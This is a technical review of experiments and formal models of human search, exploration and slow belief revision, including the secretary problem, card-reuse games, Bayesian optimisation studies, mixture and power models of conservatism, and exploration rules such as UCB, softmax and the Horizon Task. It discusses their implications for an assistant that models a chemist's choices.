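The ticket shoppers got no better over 200 rounds, perhaps because they had learned the range of prices beforehand and had little left to learn. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues) studied people who had more to learn. In its online game, players won only if they stopped at the box with the most money. They faced 7 or 15 boxes and didn't know what range of amounts to expect. The study covered 40,754 games played by 5,220 people.

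A player who knows how the sums are distributed should stop at the first of seven boxes only if its sum is in the top 12% of possible values. Playing optimally throughout wins 62% of games with seven boxes and 60% with fifteen. In their first game, people stopped at about a quarter of the boxes they should have passed, and passed at least a quarter of the boxes at which they should have stopped. Within several games, their win rate was within about five percentage points of the best possible. They corrected stopping too late faster than stopping too early, and by the fifth game they were opening about a third of a box fewer on average than in their first.

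Goldstein and colleagues found much the same improvement when they looked only at people who had played at least seven games, so it wasn't simply that good players kept playing while bad ones left. Players also recovered from misleading feedback. People who searched too long in the first game and happened to win were slower to stop in the second, but by the fifth they played as well as anyone else.

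### Going back to a good option

The chemist can always return to a recipe that worked. Participants in *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task* (Sang, Todd and colleagues, 2020) could also return to earlier finds, and they explored too much. Each of 191 students played 30 games of 20 turns with a deck of face-down cards worth 1 to 99 points. On each turn, they either turned over a new card or reused one already on the table, and scored its value either way. They could reuse a card any number of times, so a 90 found on the third turn could earn 90 points on every later turn.

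Turning over a new card therefore means giving up a turn on the best card found so far. The best plan is to turn over cards until one is good enough, then stay with it for the rest of the game. The threshold for good enough starts at about 82, drops to 76 by the middle of the game, and then falls faster.

Given the cards they saw, participants following this plan would have taken a new card on 19% of turns, but they took one on 27%. They settled on a card for good at turn 7.6 on average, compared with 5.1 under the best plan. In 5,730 games, they also went back to the deck about 2,500 times after they had begun to reuse a card, which the best plan never requires. They lost only about 4% of their points through all this, and they improved with practice.

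| Games | Turn at which players settled on a card | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 8.8 | 1,492 |
| Middle ten | 6.9 | 1,539 |
| Last ten | 6.4 | 1,553 |
| Best plan | 5.1 | 1,595 |

After each game, players learned their own score and what the best plan would have scored. But the scores gave them little reason to change their strategy. A player who uses a fixed threshold of 79 scores almost as well as the best plan, and any fixed threshold from 58 to 90 scores over 1,500.

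Much of the extra exploring may come from inconsistent choices rather than a liking for new cards. Sang and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how good a card had to be for that person to stay with it. The typical threshold started at about 81 and fell by 1.8 points a turn, while the best straight-line threshold falls by only 0.6. Someone who followed the typical threshold exactly would settle for worse cards than they should, and so explore too little.

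People didn't follow their thresholds exactly. For example, the typical threshold is down to 66 by turn 10, so a player whose best card is an 86 should keep it. But the fitted model still gives that player a 9% chance of turning over a new card, and a chance like that on every turn adds up over the second half of a game. By the last ten games, people were following their thresholds more than twice as consistently, and they explored less. The model treats anything the threshold doesn't explain as randomness, so some of that randomness could be curiosity or boredom.

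If so, the same carelessness could make people search too little for gems and explore too much with cards. A mistaken stop ends the search for gems at once. In the card game, most turns should go to the best old card, so most mistakes are explorations, and each uses up only one turn. An assistant that sees the extra exploring might conclude that the person has a large exploration weight, and so expect them to choose the more uncertain of two new options. The card game gives no evidence of that preference, because all face-down cards are equally uncertain.

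Sang and colleagues suggest that people may also have explored more because they treated the game as one where values can change. It then makes sense to check occasionally whether a better option has appeared. For example, someone who usually eats at one restaurant has good reason to retry the others, since their chefs may have changed.

Asking players about their choices didn't help explain them. After the last game, players stated the lowest card they would have stayed with at various points in a game. On average, these thresholds were flat from the second turn to the twentieth, but the thresholds implied by their choices fell steadily. Players may not have been aware of their own strategy, or they may have misread the question. Either way, an assistant that asks a person how they search shouldn't rely too much on the answer.

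Mingyu Song, Zahy Bnaya and Wei Ji Ma ran a similar game that lasted 5 to 10 turns and told people the length in advance. Sang and colleagues report that a threshold that falls linearly again described people's choices well, and that it fell more slowly in longer games. This is further evidence that people respond to the number of turns they have left.

The right amount of searching varies widely between tasks. In the classic secretary problem, an employer sees candidates one at a time, can't call anyone back, and succeeds only by hiring the best one. The employer knows only how each candidate ranks against the earlier ones. With 20 candidates, an employer following the best strategy stops at around the fourteenth on average. In the card game, which also has 20 turns, a player following the best strategy settles within six. Someone who looked at ten options in both tasks would search too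 little in the secretary problem and too much in the card game.

Some people may well carry a habit from one task to another. Of the 191 card players, 38 made choices that best fitted a rule suited to the secretary problem, which was to look at two cards and then stay with the first later card that beat both. They scored about 60 points a game less than players whose thresholds fell steadily. Practice seems to move people towards the right amount of search, whether they start with too much or too little. The card players learned to explore less. In an earlier secretary-problem experiment by Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport, people searched too little at first, then raised their success rate from 26% to 35% by searching longer. The best plan succeeds about 37% of the time.

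How much people explore also depends on what usually happens when they try something new. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* (2014), Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between familiar options and new ones. People explored too little when new options usually disappointed but occasionally paid very well, and too much when new options usually paid off but occasionally turned out disastrously. In both cases, they seemed to respond more to the most common result than to the average.

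A little experience is enough to produce this. Suppose nine in ten new recipes lower the chemist's yield by one point and the rest raise it by twenty. On average a new recipe gains 1.1 points, not counting the benefit of reusing a good one. But after trying five, the chemist has a 59% chance of having seen only losses, and could reasonably decide that new recipes aren't worth trying.

Group averages can also hide opposite habits. In bandit experiments, some people consistently favour uncertain options and others consistently avoid them, and the two can cancel out. Among the treasure hunters, some opened fewer than one box every three rounds, while others opened nearly eight a round. An assistant that starts from the average person will be badly wrong about many individuals.

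### Looking for the highest point

In the card game and the treasure hunt, people knew the range of values from the start, so they couldn't learn anything new about the other cards or boxes by looking at one. The chemist can learn about untried settings from neighbouring ones, and people are good at this. In *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, Borji and Itti asked 23 students to find the highest point on each of 25 hidden curves. The students could click anywhere along a blank screen to see the curve's height at that point, and they decided for themselves when they had found the peak. They gained 10 or 20 points for a correct answer, lost as many for a wrong one, and lost one point for each click.

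The students, none of whom were studying maths or engineering, needed 12.8 clicks on average and found the peak 74% of the time. They did worst on a curve with a single sharp spike, finding it 26% of the time, as one would expect when clicks elsewhere don't help locate it.

Borji and Itti gave the same curves to 24 standard algorithms. Some found the peak more often than the students but needed more clicks, and none did better when success and clicks counted equally. The algorithms that came closest used Bayesian optimisation, which models the unknown function, usually with a Gaussian process, and chooses each point with a rule such as UCB. They also chose points more like the students'. This gives some support to the user model of Khoshvishkaie and colleagues, which also uses a Gaussian process. But it doesn't show whether the students explored too much, because the algorithms weren't the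 best possible plan and the students beat them.

Six follow-up experiments with 76 other students are more informative about exploration because they varied the students' goal and number of clicks. In one, students saw four points on a curve, chose a fifth to look at, and then guessed the curve's height at a random place. They had no reason to look for high points, and they mostly picked places where a Gaussian process was more uncertain than at a random point.

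In another experiment, students had two clicks to find a peak, and both counted equally. Borji and Itti expected them to use the first click to learn and the second to aim for the peak, but the students aimed near the predicted peak both times. Another group could click as often as they liked, losing one point per click. They favoured uncertain places for about the first six clicks, then moved towards the predicted peak. Here too, people explored more when they had more tries, though how close they came to the right amount is unknown.

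Two studies from one laboratory in Milan used functions of two variables, like the chemist's temperature and duration, and drew nearly opposite conclusions. The first, *Modelling Human Active Search in Optimizing Black-box Functions* (Candelieri, Perego and colleagues, 2020), had 60 people search for the highest point of hidden surfaces. After each click, the researchers worked out which point each of three rules would select next, then matched each player with the rule that most often selected a point near the player's actual next click.

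The most common match was a rule called expected improvement, which picks the point with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The researchers took this match to mean that people mainly exploit, but that doesn't follow directly, because the rule also favours uncertainty. A point that could be very high or very low has a better chance of a large improvement, and a low result counts only as zero. Better evidence is that UCB matched more players when the researchers halved its exploration weight.

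In the second study, *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans*, Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2021) concluded that people sometimes "exasperate" exploration. They recruited 14 friends and relatives with no training in computing or optimisation. Each participant searched ten surfaces for the highest point, with 20 clicks per surface. The researchers then tested every click after the third.

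The test fits a Gaussian process to everything the player has seen so far, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for each of 900 points on a grid. The researchers subtract the best score so far from the predicted score to get a predicted gain, which can be negative. A point is dominated if some other point has both a higher predicted gain and a higher uncertainty. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, and choosing any of them counts as rational. The researchers call all other choices over-explorative. They repeat the calculation with five assumptions about how smooth the surface is, and count a click as rational if it lies on the frontier under any of them.

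Suppose the chemist's best yield so far is 70, and three runs are possible.

| Run | Predicted yield | Predicted gain | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | −2 | 10 |
| B | 60 | −10 | 15 |
| C | 55 | −15 | 8 |

Runs A and B are both on the frontier, since A has the better expected result and the chemist would learn more from B. Run C is worse than either on both counts, so a chemist who chooses it is over-exploring according to the test.

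"Over-explorative" is an odd name for choosing C, the least uncertain of the three options. A chemist who cared only about learning would choose B every time and count as rational. Under UCB, the scores for A, B and C are 68 + 10β, 60 + 15β and 55 + 8β, where β is the exploration weight, so a chemist picks A if β is below 1.6, B if it is above, and never C. The test detects choices that are hard to explain by either reward or learning. Someone with a far too large exploration weight could pass it on every click, so it can't detect excessive exploration as this report defines it.

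Whether people seem to explore too much also depends on how one measures uncertainty. Candelieri and colleagues tried three measures: the Gaussian process's standard deviation, a measure based on entropy (how spread out a probability distribution is), and one based on the distance from earlier clicks. The first two can level off, so that every large gap between clicks looks about equally uncertain, while distance keeps growing towards the middle of a gap. With the distance measure, more clicks counted as rational, most noticeably on two of the ten surfaces, and players made longer runs of rational choices. So a player who heads for the emptiest part of the screen may look irrational under the other measures but sensible under the distance measure.

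The researchers kept the distance measure because it classified the most choices as rational, then looked at when people made the remaining, dominated choices. On eight of the ten surfaces, players' average score so far was lower when they made a dominated choice than when they made a rational one. The difference was statistically significant on four. On one surface it was significant in the opposite direction, with an average of 319 before dominated choices and 157 before rational ones. The researchers suggest that players who are doing badly feel stressed and start to click wildly.

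The evidence for this is weak. Nobody measured stress, and a general effect of stress should not reverse so strongly on one surface. The tests also pooled the clicks of all 14 players and treated them as independent, although each player made up to 17 of the clicks tested on a surface and a player's average score changes little from one click to the next. Two or three players who scored badly and clicked oddly throughout could have produced much of the pattern without anyone changing their behaviour. Fourteen friends and relatives of the researchers are also too few to show how common such choices are among people in general.

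Some dominated choices are probably slips, and others may come from people whose picture of the surface differs from the Gaussian process model. Slow belief revision could also produce them. Suppose the chemist used to expect a yield of 75 from run C, and that poor results nearby should have lowered this to 55. If the chemist's degree of conservatism is 0.7, the chemist still expects 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 55 = 69, one point more than from run A. The chemist chooses C because it looks best, which is exploitation based on an outdated belief. An observer who assumes that the chemist updates by Bayes' rule would mistake this for over-exploration.

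## How can slow belief revision be written as a formula?

The chemist who still expected a yield of 69 from run C was following the mixture model of slow belief revision, which Khoshvishkaie and colleagues use in their assistant's user model. Much of the experimental literature uses a different formula, the power model. Both models can fit a person's first answer exactly but predict different second answers.

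### Two formulas for one answer

In the mixture model, a person's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the belief that Bayes' rule gives:

new belief = α × old belief + (1 − α) × Bayesian belief

In the power model, the person applies Bayes' rule to the odds but first raises the likelihood ratio to a power c, between 0 and 1:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

Here c is the evidence weight that Benjamin estimated from the urn experiments. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a version with a second exponent, on the old odds, which allows for base-rate neglect. Writers use "conservatism" for both the power model and the mixture. Benjamin credits Phillips and Edwards's 1966 paper with the power model, while Bervoets, Faure and Renou, in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2024), credit the same paper with the mixture.

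Suppose someone sees Edwards's eight red and four blue chips and says there is a 75% chance that they came from the mostly red urn. Bayes' rule gives 96.7%. The person should have moved 46.7 points from 50% but moved only 25, leaving 21.7, so in the mixture model α is 21.7/46.7, or 0.465. In the power model, the person's odds are 3 to 1 when they should be 29.6 to 1. Raising 29.6 to the power 0.324 gives 3, so c is 0.324.

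Now suppose the person sees an equally strong sample pointing the other way, with eight blue chips and four red. In the power model, this divides the odds by 3, returning the person to 50%. In the mixture model, we first apply Bayes' rule to the 75%, which gives 9.2%. The weighted average is then 0.465 × 75% + 0.535 × 9.2%, or about 40%. The mixture model therefore has the person favouring the mostly blue urn, even though the two samples cancel exactly.

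| Chips seen, starting from 50% | Bayes' rule | Mixture (α = 0.465) | Power (c = 0.324) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 red and 4 blue | 96.7% | 75% | 75% |
| 8 red and 4 blue, then the same again | 99.9% | 88% | 90% |
| 8 red and 4 blue, then 8 blue and 4 red | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 12 red, all at once | over 99.9% | 77% | 96% |

The models differ most in the last row. Someone who starts at 50% and gives that old belief 46.5% of the weight can't get past 77% in one step, however strong the evidence. The power model has no such limit, because it shrinks the step in the logarithm of the odds, which can grow indefinitely.

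People's answers to Kahneman and Tversky's card problems look more like a ceiling, since they barely changed as the sample grew from 6 cards to 60. To fit those answers, α has to rise from 0.40 to 0.60, and c has to fall almost to zero, from 0.54 to 0.06. Neither number is a fixed trait of the person.

In the mixture model, the result also depends on whether the evidence arrives all at once or piece by piece. With α at 0.5, four red chips shown together raise a belief from 50% to 73%, but the same four shown one at a time raise it to 82%, because the person makes half of the correct update after each chip. In the power model with a fixed c, both ways of showing the chips give the same result. The mixture is again closer to what people do, since they fall much further short of the correct belief when they see a whole sample at once. The mixture also gives the latest evidence the most influence,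 as the 40% shows. This matches some experiments but not those in which the earliest evidence counted for more.

### Coal, and what a conservative person can't choose

A formula that fits a person's stated beliefs isn't enough to predict their choices. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) works out what choices to expect under the mixture model. In its example, a person favours coal over alternative energy, but concedes that alternative energy would be better if the climate is changing. The person then learns of the scientific consensus that it is. Dynamic Consistency, a standard principle of rational choice, requires them to switch, since they have already said what they would want in that case. A conservative person may stay with coal because they don't fully believe the news.

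Suppose instead that the person favoured alternative energy all along and makes the same concession. However slowly they revise their beliefs, it would be absurd for them to switch to coal after hearing that the climate is changing. Kovach's axiom, Dynamic Conservatism, rules out only this kind of reversal. If a person prefers an option before the news and says they would prefer it given the news, they must still prefer it afterwards. Dynamic Consistency is stricter because it applies whatever the person preferred before.

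Kovach proved that someone who always maximises expected utility obeys this axiom if and only if they follow the mixture formula, with some α between 0 and 1 for each piece of news. The person is like a committee of two, in which one member never learns and the other always follows Bayes' rule. The axiom requires the person to do whatever both members agree on, and only weighted averages of the two members' beliefs guarantee this.

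With two urns, any answer between the old belief and the Bayesian one is an average of the two for some α, which is why the 75% fitted both models. Three possibilities are enough to tell the two models apart. Suppose the chemist thinks that short, medium and long runs are equally likely to be best. A new result had a 60% chance of occurring if short runs are best, 28% if medium runs are, and 1% if long runs are.

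| Belief that this length is best | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 31% | 1% |
| Mixture (α = 0.5) | 50% | 32% | 17% |
| Power (c = 0.5) | 55% | 38% | 7% |

The chemist can choose between $35 for certain and $100 if medium runs turn out to be best. They should take the $35 before seeing the result, and under Bayes' rule they should still take it afterwards. They do so in the mixture model, but in the power model they switch to the bet, which breaks the axiom. They switch because the exponent shrinks the lead of short runs over medium ones more than necessary, and medium runs gain probability as the probability of long runs drops sharply.

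The mixture has its own oddity, which is that people keep some belief in a possibility after learning it is false. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the climate wasn't changing, and whose α is 0.3, still gives that possibility 12% after news that rules it out, so they would pay for a bet on it even though they have just learned that they must lose.

### One α or many

The theorem lets α differ from one piece of news to the next, so the mixture can describe people who resist only some kinds of evidence. In Kovach's example, a supporting signal should raise a person's confidence in a theory from 62.5% to 80%, and a contrary one should lower it to 33%. If α is 0.2 for support and 0.8 for contradiction, confidence instead rises to 76.5% or falls to 57%. This pattern is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and discount evidence against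 it.

The supporting signal appears five times in eight, so this person's belief after one signal averages 69%. Before seeing any signal, they can already expect to become more confident. With the same α for both signals, the average stays at 62.5%. A single α therefore describes someone who updates slowly but without bias, while an α that varies between signals can describe someone whose beliefs drift towards a favourite theory. Kovach notes that α might also depend on whether news is good or bad, or on how familiar its source is.

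If α can differ for each signal, a model with two hypotheses can fit any shortfall but predicts nothing about the next one. Kovach showed that α is constant if the person's willingness to bet on something the news has ruled out doesn't depend on which news ruled it out. A few questions are then enough to measure α. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues assume a constant α, which would misdescribe a chemist who believes good yields at once but repeats every experiment that gives a bad one.

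Over-inference would need a negative α, which moves the belief past the Bayesian answer and can make a probability negative. Suppose the evidence should cut a probability from 10% to 1%. With α at −0.5, the new belief is 1.5 × 1% − 0.5 × 10%, or −3.5%. The power model avoids this because its probabilities stay between 0 and 1 even when c exceeds 1. Kovach leaves open what principle of choice over-inference would satisfy.

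### From two urns to a whole curve

A searcher may need to estimate an option's chance of success, which can be anything from 0 to 1, rather than judge between two urns. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) shows that the power model then describes a person who tallies successes and failures but counts each new result as a fraction of one. For example, someone who starts with every chance equally likely and lowers their estimate from 0.50 to 0.45 after one failure has counted it as 0.22 of a failure.

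The tally also shows how two different errors can produce the same answer. Suppose two people start with beliefs as firm as if they had seen four successes and four failures, and then see four more successes. The first counts each new success as half a success and ends with 6 successes and 4 failures. The second counts them in full but gives the starting belief 2.25 times its proper weight, and ends with 13 and 9. After adding the usual one success and one failure, both expect a success 58% of the time, but the second holds that belief much more firmly. If they then saw four failures and repeated their errors, the first would return to 50% and the second would fall only to 55%. Gonzalez-Fernandez can separate the two errors in a single update by having people report a whole distribution, as Howe and colleagues did.

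For an unknown function, the power model amounts to treating every measurement as noisier than it is. With the exponent c at 0.324, the person acts as if the variance of the measurement noise were about three times its true size. Their belief is still an ordinary Gaussian process, so it is easy to compute. But the exponent has no effect if the measurements are exact, so the model can't describe a chemist who disbelieves a perfectly reliable reading.

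The mixture can also describe beliefs about a surface, but its meaning is less clear there. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues write the update as the same weighted sum, with Gaussian processes in place of probabilities. At any point on the surface, let the old belief have mean m and variance v, and the Bayesian belief have mean m′ and variance v′. The new mean is αm + (1 − α)m′, but the new variance depends on what is being summed.

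If it is a mixture of distributions, the person in effect thinks that the old belief is right with probability α and the Bayesian one with probability 1 − α. The variance is then

αv + (1 − α)v′ + α(1 − α)(m − m′)²

The last term comes from the disagreement between the two beliefs. If we instead scale two independent random functions by α and 1 − α and add them, the variance of the sum is only α²v + (1 − α)²v′.

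For run C, the old expectation was 75, with an assumed standard deviation of 10, and the correct one is 55, with a standard deviation of 8. With α at 0.7, the mean is 69 whether the plus sign in the formula means a mixture of distributions or a sum of independent functions. The mixture has a standard deviation of 13.2, larger than that of either belief, and the sum has one of 7.4, smaller than either. A chemist who uses UCB with β at 1 gives run A a score of 78. Run C scores 82.2 under the mixture and 76.4 under the sum, so the chemist prefers run C to run A only under the mixture.

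The first reading, a mixture of distributions, is more sensible. When a result tells the chemist nothing about some distant point, the old and Bayesian beliefs there are the same. The mixture then leaves the uncertainty at that point unchanged, while the independent sum cuts the standard deviation there by 24%, and would do so again after every irrelevant result. If the two functions in the sum rise and fall together, their standard deviations average, which avoids this problem and puts run C at 78.4. Kovach's theorem is also about mixing probabilities, so it supports the first reading.

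Under that reading, the disagreement term is largest where a result has most contradicted the person's old belief. A slow reviser with a positive exploration weight will therefore be drawn to those points and look more exploratory than β alone would make them. The exact mixture is awkward to compute because each new result can double the number of Gaussian processes in it, to more than a million after 20 results. In practice, a single approximate process has to replace them. The next Bayesian step depends on the current variance, so the two readings can also give different means from the second result onwards.

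### When it helps to be slow

Bayes' rule is the right standard for someone whose list of possible explanations includes the true one. Bervoets and colleagues asked what happens when the list omits it. Suppose a reaction works two thirds of the time, but a chemist assumes it works either three quarters or one quarter of the time. After 13 successes and 7 failures, a chemist who follows Bayes' rule is 99.9% sure that it works three quarters of the time. More data will make them surer, and they will never stop overestimating how often the reaction works.

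Bervoets and colleagues proved that a mixture-model learner can do better, provided that α rises towards 1 as results accumulate, for example by taking a tenth of the correct step at the tenth result and a hundredth at the hundredth. A chemist who learns this way ends up 5/6 sure that the success rate is three quarters and 1/6 sure that it is one quarter, which together predict success two thirds of the time. In general, the Bayesian settles on the single explanation closest to the truth, while the slow learner's predictions approach the best blend of all the listed explanations. In another of their examples, a learner wrongly assumes that diet and sleep affect health independently. Every explanation on the list has that flaw, but a blend of them can reproduce the missing link between diet and sleep.

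The benefit comes from how the mixture treats people who are nearly certain. If the person with an α of 0.465 is now 99% sure of the mostly red urn, another eight red chips and four blue would count for only 22% of their proper weight, measured in log odds, while four red and eight blue would count for 79%. Evidence against a confident belief therefore changes it much more than evidence for it, so the learner never locks on to a wrong explanation while evidence against it keeps coming in.

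The power model does not protect the learner from false certainty. With c fixed at 0.324, evidence still accumulates without limit, and the learner becomes as falsely certain as the Bayesian after about three times as many results. Revising too little therefore helps only when the shortfall is in percentage points.

A slow learner can also end up further from the truth than a Bayesian. Suppose a catalyst is fresh, and a test strip turns blue two thirds of the time with a fresh catalyst. The chemist overrates the strip, and thinks that blue appears 90% of the time with a fresh catalyst and 10% with a spent one. The Bayesian becomes certain that the catalyst is fresh, while the slow learner's belief stops at 71%. If the chemist instead has the colours backwards (10% and 90%), the Bayesian becomes certain that the catalyst is spent, while the slow learner keeps a belief of 7/24, or 29%, that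 it is fresh. Bervoets and colleagues found that slowness brings the belief closer to the true state only when Bayes' rule would not have reached it.

These results describe the very long run, but a chemist may have only 20 tries. They also depend on α rising with experience. Bervoets and colleagues justify this with the finding that people's revisions fall further short of what the evidence warrants when samples are larger, but most of that evidence comes from samples that people saw all at once. If α stays constant and the true explanation is missing from the list, the belief never settles. It keeps moving around the best blend and stays close to it only if α is near 1. A person who revises that slowly would learn very little in 20 tries.

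### Doubting the source

*Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) derives conservatism from Bayes' rule. The person in the model follows the rule perfectly but isn't sure that the evidence comes from the process they were told about. They give that process probability τ, and some other process they imagine probability 1 − τ. If the other process is pure noise, their new belief is a mixture of the old belief and the Bayesian one. The weight on the old belief, α, is the probability, after seeing the evidence, that it was noise.

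This α depends on how surprising the evidence is. Suppose a working sensor gives a certain reading 70% of the time when the catalyst is fresh and 30% when it is spent, and both are equally likely. The chemist is 90% sure that the sensor works, and thinks a broken one would give this reading half the time whether the catalyst is fresh or spent. After the reading, they are 68% sure that the catalyst is fresh, close to the 70% they would reach if they fully trusted the sensor. Now suppose a working sensor gives the reading a tenth as often, at 7% and 3%. The likelihood ratio is the same, so someone who fully trusts the sensor would again reach 70%. But the chemist now thinks the sensor is more likely broken than working, and only reaches 59%. Their α has risen from 0.10 to 0.53.

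Noor and Yang show that this sensitivity to rarity distinguishes doubt from other departures from Bayes' rule. In the power model, for instance, a signal affects beliefs only through its likelihood ratio. They cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people did update less, on average, when the signal was rarer but its likelihood ratio was the same. The difference matters in practice because an assistant could help a doubtful chemist update faster by showing that the sensor works, but this wouldn't help a chemist who trusts the sensor and combines its readings badly.

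Doubt weakens the effect of evidence when the person suspects noise, but can strengthen it when they suspect that the evidence is more informative than they have been told. Suppose the card players in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment put 80% trust in the stated proportions of the deck, and otherwise assumed a deck in which a card would take them to 64%. A card that should take them to 55% would then take them to 56.8%, and one that should take them to 90% would take them to 84.8%. The fitted answers were 56.5% and 83%, so a single level of trust roughly reproduces both over-inference and under-inference. It fails for evenly mixed decks, where it predicts an answer of 52.8% but nearly everyone said 50%.

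## How can excessive exploration be written as a formula?

Khoshvishkaie and colleagues describe how strongly a person tends to explore with one number, the weight β in the UCB rule. Psychologists also use rules in which people explore by choosing partly at random, and economists use rules in which people stop once an option is good enough. A person may also plan carefully but for the wrong number of tries. Any of these can lead someone to explore once too often, but they predict different choices afterwards.

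### A bonus for uncertainty

In the known-against-untried example, the known option's UCB score is 0.6 whatever β is, because its average is certain and so gets no uncertainty bonus. The untried option has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so it scores higher once β exceeds 0.1/0.289, or 0.346. Someone with a β of 0.4 tries it even when they have one try left and can't use anything they learn, and on average they get 0.1 less than the known option would give them.

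Whether a β of 0.4 is excessive depends on how many tries are left, and with five left the same choice is correct. Subtracting 0.5 from each break-even payoff in the earlier table and dividing by 0.289 gives the β that matches the best plan: 0.47 with five tries left, 0.40 with four, 0.31 with three, 0.19 with two and 0 with one. A person whose β stays at 0.4 therefore explores too much with three tries or fewer, and slightly too little with five. If the known option paid 0.62, they would take it with five tries left, although the best plan would be to try the other option.

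Whether a fixed β is excessive depends on how many tries are left, and any fixed β above zero is excessive on the last try. Lowering β on a schedule would help, but no schedule matches the best plan exactly, because the right β also depends on an option's past results. With two tries left, the right β is 0.19 for an untried option, 0.18 for one that has failed once and 0.14 for one that has succeeded once.

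The mistake matters more when there are always new things to try. Suppose the chemist has a standard recipe worth 0.6 and an endless supply of new ones, each like the untried option. With β at 0.4, a new recipe scores 0.615, so the chemist never uses the standard one. They try new recipes until one works, and if none has worked by the final run, they use that run on a new one too.

*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* distinguishes information seeking, which increases with the number of choices remaining, from uncertainty seeking, which does not. By this distinction, a fixed β describes uncertainty seeking, even when it happens to produce the right choice.

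Expected improvement, the rule that matched the most players in the first Milan study, explores even more in this example. The untried option has an expected improvement of 0.08 because it could turn out better than 0.6, while the known option scores zero because it can't improve on itself. Someone using this rule keeps picking the other option however often it fails, because some chance of improvement always remains. That makes sense if only the best result counts, but not if every result counts toward a total. The rule has no setting for exploring less, although Candelieri and colleagues mention an optional parameter for exploring more.

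### Choosing partly at random

Under the softmax rule, a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. When τ is zero, the person always picks the best option, and when it is very high, they pick all options about equally often. Under the ε-greedy rule, a person picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option that looks best. Thompson sampling has no parameter for randomness. The person draws one value at random from their beliefs about each option, then picks the option with the highest draw.

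The table shows how often each rule picks the uncertain option when the known one pays 0.6.

| Rule | One try left | Five tries left | Four left, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| UCB, β = 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Expected improvement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 27% | 27% | 6% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 40% | 16% |
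| Best plan for three tries too many | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every rule except the two plans gives the same answer with one try left as with five, but the rules allow different mistakes. Softmax can't describe a person who usually picks the option with the lower expected value, because it never gives that option a probability above one half. It does make large mistakes rarer than small ones, whereas an ε-greedy person is as likely to pick a terrible option as one slightly worse than the best.

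Softmax also produces more exploration when there are more options. With τ at 0.1, a person choosing between options worth 0.9 and 0.4 takes the better one 99% of the time. If there are 49 options worth 0.4 instead of one, that falls to 75%, although the person is just as careful in each comparison. An assistant that measured τ when the chemist chose between two recipes would be wrong to expect the same share of mistakes when the chemist chooses among fifty.

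Under Thompson sampling, a person explores less as they learn more, which is often sensible. A person who learns little from each result stays too uncertain, so their draws remain widely scattered and they explore too much. Slow belief revision can therefore cause excessive exploration even in someone who has no preference for exploring.

Researchers often combine these rules. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, the most general version of the UCB model has a bonus for uncertainty, a softmax temperature, an ε term and a flat bonus for an option the person has never tried. The flat bonus could describe a chemist who wants to try every recipe once and then loses interest, while a large uncertainty bonus (a large β) would keep the chemist coming back to a recipe as long as its yield remained uncertain.

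### Telling a preference from an error

Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, which is a preference for uncertain options, from random exploration, which comes from chance variation in choices. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary bandit task because people more often choose the options they like, so the options they know least about usually also look worst.

Robert Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem with the Horizon Task, introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Participants choose between two slot machines whose payoffs vary around fixed averages, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictate the first four plays. In some games, participants play each machine twice. In others, they play one machine once and the other three times, so they know less about the first machine regardless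 of its payoffs. Participants then get either one or six free choices, and the researchers analyze only the first free choice.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, give the formula for that choice:

probability of choosing left = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / (√2·σ)))

ΔR is how many more points the left machine has paid on average so far than the right one. ΔI is 1 if the person knows less about the left machine, −1 if they know less about the right one, and 0 if they know both equally well. A is the information bonus in points, B is a habit of favouring the left, and σ is the amount of noise. If A is 5 and B is 0, a person is equally likely to choose either machine when the one they know less about has paid 5 points less on average. A larger σ makes the person less responsive to differences in payoff but doesn't move that balance point.

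Among the 46 participants, both the bonus and the noise were larger with six choices left than with one. So people adjust their exploration to the number of tries, which a fixed β or τ can't represent. The increase in noise may also be useful. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that random exploration can come close to the best possible performance if the amount of randomness is right.

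The games with one free choice also provide a direct test for excessive exploration, because a person in those games can't use what they learn. A positive bonus in these games is therefore excessive by the reward-maximising standard. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses the choices in these games as a baseline for each person's attitude to ambiguity and general inconsistency. A larger bonus with six choices left may be exactly right, and comparing the two groups of games can't show whether it is.

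Slow belief revision can inflate both measures. If someone takes in only half of every payoff difference, the formula fits their choices equally well with twice the noise and twice the bonus, so they would look more careless and more curious than they are.

Feng and colleagues also used response times to study why choices become noisier, because choices alone don't show whether someone decided hastily or was less influenced by the payoffs. People answered faster with six choices left, but the weaker influence of payoffs accounted for most of the extra noise.

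Samuel Gershman and colleagues instead varied the uncertainty itself in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020). They had 31 people choose between two options, each labelled "safe" or "risky". Safe options always paid the same amount within a block of trials, while the payouts of risky ones varied around a fixed average. With one option of each kind, a UCB chooser leans towards the risky one. With two risky options, a bonus gives neither a relative advantage, but a Thompson chooser becomes less consistent than with two safe ones.

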